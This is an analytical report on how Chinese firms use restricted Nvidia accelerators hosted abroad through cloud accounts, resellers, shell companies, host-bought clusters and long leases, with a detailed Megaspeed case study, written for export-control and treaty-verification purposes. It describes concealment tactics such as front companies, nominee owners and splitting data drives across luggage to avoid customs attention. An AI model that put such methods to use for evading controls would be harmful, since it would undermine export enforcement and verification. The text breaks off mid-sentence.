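# Foreign-hosted clusters and shell companies as routes to concealed AI compute

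## When does using AI compute abroad amount to concealment?

Foreign-hosted AI compute is computing power located in one country that a company or government from another uses to train or run AI models. Much of this use is ordinary business. For about two decades, cloud companies have sold remote access, which lets customers use a machine over a network without possessing it. The practice has become contentious with AI because it lets companies use chips they are not allowed to import. It can also be hard to trace, since the customer named in the contract may not be the party whose models run on the machines.

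AI models are trained and run on accelerators, chips that do the required arithmetic far faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia, the US company that leads the market, makes the best-known ones, the H100 and the newer Blackwell-generation B200. A server often holds eight accelerators, and a fast network links many servers into a cluster so that all the chips can work on one model. Opinions differ on how big a cluster has to be before it matters. A draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers anything above 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with thousands of chips running for several months. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according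 to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Satellite images don't show who rents the machines inside a data center, whatever its size.

### US chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, announced a rule to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). The rule requires a company to get a license from the US government before it ships such a chip to China.

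Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips with slower links between chips. BIS closed that gap in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. It began to consider a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, and its performance density, which is TPP per unit of chip area. BIS later imposed a license requirement on sales of the weaker H20 chip to China, then approved sales a few months later, in August 2025. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

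All of these measures dealt with shipments. As late as September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain open to China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted Chinese access through cloud services in other countries, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Only the November 2026 rule, in force since 19 November, requires a license for chips in data centers abroad that provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule also makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. Calling a rental before 19 November 2026 "lawful" therefore follows how reporters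 and analysts read the rules at the time.

### Who does what in a data center

Press accounts often speak of "a Chinese data center in Malaysia" or "Tencent's chips in Japan". Such phrases can cover half a dozen companies:

- The landlord owns the land and the building, with its power supply and cooling, and may own no computers at all.
- The chip owner holds title to the accelerators.
- The operator runs the data center or sells access to its machines.
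- A reseller rents capacity in bulk and lets it out again. It is one kind of intermediary, a company that stands between the supplier of hardware or compute and the party that finally uses it.
- The tenant signs the rental contract, possibly on behalf of someone else.
- The end user trains or runs its models on the machines.

One company may fill all these roles, as Google does when it trains a model in its own data center. In other cases, the roles are split between companies in different countries. For example, the Chinese technology company Tencent reportedly uses chips in a data center near Osaka. According to Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times, the Japanese company Datasection operates the data center, owns the B200 chips and rents out the computing, while Tencent only uses it. A register of chip owners would correctly list those B200s as Japanese-owned but would not show that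 Tencent uses them.

Even the operator can be hard to identify. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 data center projects outside the United States, some still at the planning stage. They found no operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they found no operator for 48%. These figures measure what a public search turns up, and most of the unnamed operators are presumably not hiding. Public information on tenants is likely to be even scarcer, because operators usually have to advertise for customers and tenants have no such reason to make themselves known.

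### Rental, disguise and diversion

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with benchmark scores close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Remote use was generally legal at the time, and the enforcement arm of BIS treated the two separately when it opened a review a few days later. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that the agency began one list of countries whose black markets move chips physically into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use them remotely. The second list covers two quite different situations, depending on whether the Chinese firm appears under its own name.

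The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Many smaller cloud companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were also open to Chinese customers. In an open rental, the customer signs the contract in its own name and the operator knows whom it is serving. According to Tom's Hardware, leasing from a foreign-owned data center abroad was legal before November 2026, even when the end user was Chinese.

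Other firms rent through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and exists to hold assets or sign contracts. Its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the paperwork names someone else. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean firm named Megaspeed, but the two companies do not deal with each other directly. Documents that Bloomberg reviewed, and that The Next Web describes, show that Alibaba acts through a Singaporean shell controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. The arrangement does not require any chip to enter China. The rules at the time did not require Alibaba to keep its role hidden, and neither company has explained why it did. One plausible reason is that a lawful rental can become unlawful at short notice, as the November 2026 rule has since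 shown.

The Tencent case falls between open rental and disguise. The arrangement broke no rule then in force, according to *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny the arrangement, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no" (Asianet Newsable, citing Barron's). Many businesses refuse to name their customers, which is much milder than putting an unknown company in the customer's place, although outsiders learn equally little from either.

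Diversion, by contrast, means physically moving controlled chips to a place or user for which they were not authorized. The research organization C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In a much larger alleged case, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a pass-through company, according to the research group Epoch AI. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the unnamed company in the case as a Bangkok firm behind Thailand's national AI effort, and Alibaba as one of several suspected final customers. If those chips did reach China, they are no longer hosted abroad, although the paperwork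 still lists them there.

Shell companies are used in both disguise and diversion, which causes much of the confusion in reporting. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. It bought them through a broker in Malaysia, who had it set up a Malaysian shell with no visible link to the parent. Alibaba used its shell to rent compute, while the appliance company used its shell to buy hardware, but the two could look much the same in a company register. They differ in where the chips go, which outsiders often cannot see. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Such a gap could mean either diversion or undisclosed data centers.

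### Hidden from whom?

Compute can be concealed from one party but visible to another, because the chip supplier, the host state, the government that controls exports and the verifier of a treaty hold different records. The table gives the usual position of each, though individual cases vary.

| Observer | Open rental | End user behind an intermediary | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Knows the buyer, seldom the buyer's tenants | Knows the buyer, or a company that stands in for it | Has a false buyer or destination on its books |
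| Host state | Knows the building and perhaps the operator | May also have the shell in its company register, without the owner behind it | Has import papers for chips that have left or never arrived |
| Government that controls exports | Received no routine notice of tenants before November 2026 | Finds no restricted name when it checks the tenant | Has shipping or license papers that are untrue |
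| Treaty verifier | Depends on a declaration by the host state or the end user | May have the cluster on its list under the wrong user | Looks for the chips in the wrong country |

The first column involves no lie or crime, yet three of the four observers may be unable to tell whose models run on the machines. Where no law requires anyone to report a tenant, there may be no official record of one, and host states can end up relying on press reports about their own territory. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking press reports about the use of Nvidia chips in the country, while promising to act firmly against any company that broke Malaysian or international trade rules (Fortune, 2025). Asking the operator does not always help, because data center operators and local regulators in Southeast Asia often lack reliable, current information on who owns their customers, according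 to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*.

The exporting government similarly has difficulty telling from a customer's registered name who is behind it. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* describes how subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which are Singaporean businesses on paper, legally buy AI services from OpenAI and Google. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Some customers may also choose a location to avoid being observed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Chinese firms most likely prefer data centers in third countries to those in the United States, because Washington has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence at home. Carnegie has little information about Chinese use of US data centers, so this is an informed guess.

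These cases suggest that foreign use becomes concealment when someone arranges names, papers or hardware so that a party with good reason to ask would get a wrong answer. A firm that rents abroad and keeps quiet about it is only withholding information, usually information that nobody has a right to demand. By this test, Google's Chinese customers are not engaged in concealment, but the appliance company plainly was. Alibaba's chain of companies also counts as concealment if its purpose was to keep Alibaba's name out of the contract, which the documents suggest but do not prove. Legality is a separate question, since a disguised rental could be lawful in 2025 and an undisguised one can need a license today.

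### What declarations by territory would miss

An international agreement that limits AI training would make failure to declare compute a breach, because such agreements start with each state telling its partners what it has. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. The difficulty is deciding which state must declare what. Under the draft treaty, each party must ensure that every covered cluster "within their jurisdiction" is in a declared facility. If jurisdiction means territory, a state that rents 10,000 accelerators in another country can file a complete and truthful declaration without mentioning them. The host state might declare them if it has joined the agreement and knows about them, but a list of chips and addresses would still not connect them to the state that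 uses them. If the host state has not joined, nobody declares them. Richardson and colleagues note that international law also lets a state claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad, but that helps only where somebody can establish whose company it is. Private estimates also leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and leave hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner. Even the traced chips may be owned by a company like Datasection and used by one like Tencent.

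Nearly all the public evidence on these arrangements concerns Chinese firms and US export controls, because that is where the motive and the investigators have been. US companies also use foreign-hosted compute, and they operate 48% of the projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues recorded, by investment value. None of the evidence shows cheating on a treaty, since no agreement that limits AI training is in force. The cases do help show how easily outsiders can detect a hidden user or a hidden shipment, but they include only those that came to light. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips, because it counted only those named in the available documents. The firms that rented abroad also did so while renting was allowed, and they had far less to lose from exposure than a state secretly breaking an agreement. On the other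 hand, the reporters and analysts who found them had no declarations to check against what they saw and no right to enter a building, and a verifier might have both.

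## How are these arrangements built, and who knows what?

Since 2023 reporters have described four main ways in which Chinese firms and institutes use restricted chips abroad. Some open an account with a cloud company, directly or through a reseller. Some set up a local company to rent servers. Others find a host that will buy a whole cluster for them, and the largest firms sign long leases. The more elaborate arrangements are not necessarily better hidden. A Shanghai start-up signed in its own name to use a $100 million cluster in Indonesia, while a developer that rented ordinary servers in Malaysia switched to a new front company to attract less scrutiny.

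### Accounts with global cloud companies

Cloud companies let customers choose where their rented machines are located, so a Beijing firm that cannot import an H100 can rent one in a data center outside China. In mid-2024, The Information reported that Google and Microsoft offered this kind of access. The report's sources on Microsoft were an employee who knew the service and a person directly involved in the sales, according to Asia Times. heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft* adds that Microsoft offered H100s and their predecessor, the A100. Google said it was confident that its service met US export rules. Some Chinese firms rent inside the United States. Data Center Dynamics, also following The Information, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, rented Nvidia chips from Oracle on US soil.

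When a customer buys through a reseller, the cloud company may know only the reseller. Reuters found such cases in 2024 when it reviewed more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reports that Reuters found at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and all four used Chinese intermediaries. The table shows the purchases from Reuters' published list that involved a named intermediary and advanced chips.

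| Buyer | What it sought | Intermediary | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100 and H100 servers | Yunda Technology | 200,000 |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | 85,000 |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Not given |
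| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | 196,000 |
| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Beijing Parallel Technology | Almost 500,000 |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with A100 computing power | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology | Not given |

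Most of these purchases were small. Southern University paid the equivalent of about $1.20 per chip per hour, and at that rate Shenzhen University's budget would have run one eight-chip server for about four months. The Suzhou request, for 4,000 chips, was much larger and is the hardest to locate, because Reuters could not find out which cloud provider was behind the Hefei company. The chips may even have been in China, since a tender for computing power does not have to specify where the machines are.

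The Fujian college's tender shows that such papers can overstate what a buyer gets. AWS replied that most of the money went to skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. The reply also suggests that AWS could trace an account behind a reseller once a reporter supplied the college's name. Until then, anyone who searched the Chinese databases might have known more about the customer than AWS did.

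None of this broke US export rules, which did not yet cover remote use. But a reseller could help a customer get around a supplier's own terms. China's state-backed National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which works on chip design, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, which Anthropic did not offer to users in China.

Public tenders remain a useful source. C4ADS used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. But private companies like ByteDance do not have to publish their purchases this way, and a state that wanted to hide compute could keep its tenders out of public databases.

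### A local company that rents servers

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model and flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

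The developer had used the same data center in July 2024, through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought a local name might draw less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur. Huang and Lin found its entry in the corporate register, which listed three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

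This is more clearly concealment than using a reseller account, because the stated purpose of the new name was to get past people who were checking. The data center suggested the new name. It had served the developer under the old one and knew who the customer was. An auditor who asked for the tenant's registration would have received documents for a real Malaysian company with Malaysian directors and no Chinese name on the first page.

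This time the engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The year before, they had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage. They used drives because they expected an internet transfer to take months. That is about right for a slow connection, since 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second it takes less than a day, so a tenant with a faster connection would not need to carry drives. The finished model is small enough to send home over an ordinary connection.

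Huang and Lin wrote that the layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone had violated US rules or guidance. Asia Times later recalled the Journal as saying, less cautiously, that the trip did not appear to violate any law. Remote use itself was not restricted. In May 2025, two months after the trip, the US government warned American companies to take steps against the use of their chips for training Chinese models. The developer might have been in more trouble if somebody had lied to Nvidia's auditors, but nobody has publicly alleged this. According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to follow local laws and opposed pressure on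 other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

The account relies on people involved in the plans and on the registry document. Huang and Lin do not name the developer or the data center, so outsiders cannot check the story against Nvidia's or Malaysia's records.

Two smaller cases in the same report show how the user can change without the hardware moving. A Beijing technology firm took over the lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had first set aside for an American cloud company. A check at the time of sale might have found only the American company and raised no concern. In the other case, a fund bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data center after it had found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put in $5 million and recalled being told of "promised returns" and the need to move before the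 rules tightened. The fund's investors, the data center and the tenants could each know a different part of the arrangement.

### A cluster that the host buys for one tenant

Renting existing servers limits a tenant to what is already there. A tenant that wants the newest chips in quantity can instead find a host willing to buy them. The Wall Street Journal traced such a deal in November 2025, and Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) sets out its steps:

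1. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in California.
2. Aivres found a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that Fudan University professor Qi Yuan founded.
3. With that customer lined up, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison agreed in mid-2024 to buy 32 GB200 server racks from Aivres for about $100 million.
4. Indosat put the racks in a Jakarta data center for INF to use remotely, in financial modeling and in scientific work such as drug discovery.

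Tom's Hardware notes that each rack holds 72 chips. That makes 2,304 chips in all, at roughly $43,000 each including the surrounding equipment. Installation was still under way when the Journal published its report.

Indosat bought the cluster because INF, a Chinese firm, would use it, rather than renting out spare machines it already had. A record of the sale would still show an American company selling to an Indonesian one. Indosat was also a well-known buyer. Fortune (2026) describes it as Indonesia's second-largest mobile telecom company, an affiliate of Qatar's Ooredoo, and Nvidia's first cloud partner in the country.

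Lawyers considered the deal legal as long as INF stayed away from military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. INF said it does no military work and follows US export rules. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said his company treats all foreign clients alike once they meet the regulations, and that INF never gets physical access to the chips. Restricting physical access helps prevent diversion of the chips, but it doesn't tell Indosat what INF trains, which the lawyers' condition depends on. Nvidia said it vets its partners thoroughly.

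People familiar with the talks told the Journal that Fudan representatives took part, although INF signed the deal. If that is right, outsiders could know the tenant's name but not who else would benefit from the computing. Critics of the current rules worry about China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. None of the accounts includes evidence that INF or Fudan intended to use the Jakarta chips for the military.

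Some retellings also give a different location for the chips. PC Gamer wrote that they "made their way to China" through an Indonesian company, and Asia Times later said the Journal had reported that Aivres servers were diverted into China. In the fuller account, the racks were in Jakarta and only their computing power went to a Chinese user. A verifier would look for missing hardware in the first case and an undeclared tenant in the second.

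### Aivres and its link to Inspur

INF's name was on its contract, but the ownership of the company that sold the hardware is harder to trace. In March 2023 BIS put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the US considers a security risk. Many chip companies were unsure what this meant for Inspur's subsidiaries. An export lawyer quoted in Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* said many clients had paused shipments to the subsidiaries while assessing the situation.

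Inspur's California business then changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to a September 2026 New York Times investigation summarized in IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). Asia Times traced the change in company filings. In the August 2023 interim report of Inspur's listed unit, its wholly owned US distribution business appeared as Aivres Systems rather than Inspur Systems, the name in an earlier filing. The April 2024 annual report no longer mentioned the business. By November 2025, the Journal was reporting that Inspur held a stake of about a third, in Aivres according to Asia Times and in Aivres's parent according to PC Gamer. These reports are consistent if Inspur reduced its holding in between, but an outsider could not tell from the public filings how it did so or who received the stake.

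The size of Inspur's stake in Aivres matters because a September 2025 BIS rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies that a listed firm owns by half or more. The rule would not have covered Aivres, because Inspur's reported stake is below half and Aivres is a US company. BIS listed six more Inspur units in March 2025, five in China and one in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

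The INF deal was a small part of Aivres's business. The New York Times found that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including over $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. The servers ultimately reached customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Megaspeed, whose chips Alibaba uses, likewise got most of its Nvidia hardware from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company, according to the Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

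US law forbids companies anywhere from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company. Aivres would have broken this law if it acted for Inspur rather than for itself. Federal officials have begun to look into its business, but four of them told the New York Times that the status of the inquiry was unclear. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with export rules. Aivres's exports and its origin in Inspur are well documented, but it is only suspected of breaking the law.

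### Long leases by large firms

China's largest technology companies use the same method for longer periods and on a larger scale. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), the full report as published in The Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter who said that training abroad had risen steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. The companies usually lease data centers that non-Chinese firms own and operate.

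A Singapore-based operator called the arrangement "all legally compliant", and the Financial Times agreed because the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters' *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) says the agency could not immediately verify the story. It gives no data center names, chip numbers or contract lengths, and does not establish who signs the contracts. Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips through a chain of companies, which shows that a lease with a foreign operator can involve a shell company on the tenant's side.

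The report gives two reasons why some Chinese training stays in China. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so a model they customize on a Chinese client's data has to stay there. DeepSeek, a developer known for its low-cost models, was training inside China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the export bans took effect.

A later deal shows how large such leases can get. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Reuters, the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani then operated about $100 million worth. Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster and that Aivres would supply it. Aolani would legally be a cloud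 provider, but adding hardware worth about 25 times what it already had for one customer would make it dependent on that customer, much as Indosat's purchase depended on INF. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal provided that the companies built the cluster in line with US export controls. ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

A Chinese firm can also install its own server cabinets in a Southeast Asian data center, industry experts told Asia Times. Someone then has to import the machines for the firm, which should leave customs records that renting does not. The host would know who owned the cabinets, or at least which company had brought them, but it might not control the machines.

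Nvidia recently began pressing hosts about their tenants. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes a quota under which 51% of a cloud partner's business must be non-Chinese, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a revenue threshold. This might limit a host like Aolani that grows around one Chinese customer. But the percentage doesn't identify the tenants, and the quota works only if hosts correctly count a Chinese tenant as Chinese even when it is a Malaysian company with an offshore parent.

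Later in November 2026, after the new US rule took effect, the server makers Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that their orders would not ship. *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia had told the two companies to stop and that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Even a lasting halt would leave the servers already in those countries in place, and they could still be rented to new tenants.

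### Where the end user's name drops out

The company that runs the machines often knows the most about who is using them. The Malaysian data center and Indosat both knew their real customers. Reseller accounts are an exception, since the reseller can know more than the company that runs the machines. Questioning hosts would be a useful first step for a verifier able to do so, though hosts earn money from their tenants and may help to hide them.

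Reporters have found out much less about banks. INF's deal and the Malaysian server fund both had a tenant before anyone bought hardware. A bank asked to finance such a purchase would presumably want to see the rental contract, because the rent repays the loan. The bank would then learn which company signed it, but that company might be a shell.

The end user's government has the easiest access to the company behind the shell, because that company has its head office in the government's territory. Beijing also takes an interest in where its firms get their chips. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Chinese authorities asked major technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. This doesn't prove that Beijing knew of any particular rental. But in an agreement between states, the government best able to identify the user could also have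 the most reason to withhold the name. The table shows the usual position, though its rows on banks and the home government are largely inference.

| Party | What it normally sees | Where the end user's name drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The server maker that buys the chips, and often the host that receives them | At the host, unless an audit gets past the tenant's registered name |
| Server maker | The host's order and the delivery address | At the sale, unless the server maker finds the tenant itself, as Aivres did for INF |
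| Host | The tenant's contract, payments and use of the machines | At a reseller or shell, unless the host knows who is behind it |
| Bank or investor | The borrower's finances and probably the main rental contract | At the company that signed the contract; a fund's investors may not see even that |
| Host state | Import papers, the building and the company register | At the offshore parent of a local tenant; a foreign tenant may have no local entry |
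| End user's own government | The end user's head office and, for state bodies, tenders and budgets | Nowhere, if it asks the company; its foreign partners depend on what it declares |

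## What does the Megaspeed case show?

Megaspeed International is a Singaporean cloud company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia in under three years. US officials have suspected since 2024 that some of its chips went on to China, though no public evidence proves that any did. BIS put the company on the Entity List in November 2026. Megaspeed is the best-documented case of a large foreign-hosted cluster with an obscured user, because reporters, researchers and officials have examined it using ownership filings, customs data, site visits and interviews.

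### Two changes of owner in 2023

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent, 7Road, was a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, as The New York Times found. Under US law, a Chinese subsidiary could not have made the purchases that Megaspeed later made. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which follows a Bloomberg investigation, describes how the company stopped being one:

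1. About March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a company in the British Virgin Islands. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, controlled the buyer.
2. In November 2023 Huang Le Ltd. sold the business, by now Megaspeed, to a Singaporean shell company that belonged to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean.
3. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

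Nvidia can hardly have vetted a new partner in four days, so it was probably already considering Megaspeed while Alice Huang's company owned it. The sale to Tan may have been meant to make the appointment easier, but the dates alone don't prove it.

Megaspeed also stopped listing Alice Huang as managing director after the company's first eight months, according to The New York Times. If those months ran from March, they ended at about the time of the second sale. But she still represented Megaspeed at a gathering of Nvidia customers in Taipei in June 2024, and officials who questioned her in 2025 treated her as its chief executive. Anyone who relied on the company's filings would have thought she had given up both ownership and management in 2023.

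Reuters later reviewed more than 30 financial records, corporate filings and company materials, and described Alice Huang as having become Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, in a report carried by The Business Times as *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026). That description fits the months before November 2023. If it was still true afterwards, Tan owned the company in name only.

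Tan is hard to find. The New York Times, which calls him James Tan, followed the shell company's address to an accounting firm in Singapore, where employees did not know how to reach him. Business records and his social media account placed him in Shanghai. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced the address of Monster Investment, a firm he owns, to a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of it. Many small companies use an accountant's address, but this is odder for the owner of a company that spends billions of dollars.

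Other addresses were no more informative. Shipping records placed Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, at a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) describes the Thai company's registered address as a two-desk office in a Bangkok co-working space. Filings for affiliates in the United States and Australia list a shop in Seymour, Victoria, as the home address of their only officer, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026). Inspectors did find Megaspeed's hardware in real data centers, but the registered addresses would not have led anyone to it.

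C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership in September 2026 and found "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. This finding is tentative, but it goes beyond the single Singaporean owner on paper. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect the company to historical Chinese state investment. That history is unsurprising, since Megaspeed was once a subsidiary of 7Road. It is harder to determine whether any Chinese interest survived the two sales.

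Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders" and that a company headquartered outside China owned and operated it. The first claim may accurately describe the share register. The second is more doubtful, because a human resources manager in Singapore told The New York Times that most of the directors she knew of were based in China and seldom visited.

### $4.6 billion in hardware

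Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or around 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath cites from Bloomberg. More than half of the chips were Blackwells. The imports were worth about 800 times the cash the company had held.

Individual customs entries can be very detailed. One from 27 June 2024 records Speedmatrix importing $25.4 million worth of servers by air from Los Angeles, and lists the server model, the type of chip (the H800) and the exporter, Aivres. The New York Times counted more than 200 such shipments to Speedmatrix by June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. About half, by value, arrived in the first three months.

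The two totals are far apart, even though, according to the Times' trade records, shipments of advanced chips had stopped by late July 2025. Imports into Indonesia probably explain part of the difference, and shipments under other company names may explain more of it. An investigator who searched Malaysian data for Speedmatrix alone would have found less than half the hardware that Bloomberg did.

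In 2025, the source of Megaspeed's money was unclear. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) has since reported billion-dollar prepayments linked to AI computing rentals. Prepayments would explain how a company with so little cash could buy so many chips without a secret investor. They would also make Megaspeed similar to Indosat and Aolani, which bought clusters with a particular tenant in mind. But if the tenant's money bought the chips, Megaspeed's ownership of them is weak evidence of who had the most at stake.

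### Comparing imports with installed chips

Suspicion of diversion rests largely on comparing the number of chips a company has imported with the number its known data centers hold. Investigators estimate the second number from the data centers' capacity or from a count on site. The difference is the number of chips still unexplained. This method can work without the company's cooperation, although a count on site requires access.

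Accounts of the comparison differ slightly. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* compares imports with the capacity of disclosed data centers. Bloomberg's summary, reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, says that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI interprets Bloomberg's reporting as being about the Malaysian sites specifically. "Tens of thousands" should mean at least 20,000, which would be about 15% of all the chips imported.

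Capacity is easiest to compare by electric power. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, 136,000 chips would need at least 136 megawatts, and more in practice because Blackwells use more power per chip. An operator could not run that many in an ordinary office building, but it could spread them over rented halls in several data centers. An investigator who missed one hall would then overestimate the number of missing chips.

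There are several other innocent explanations:

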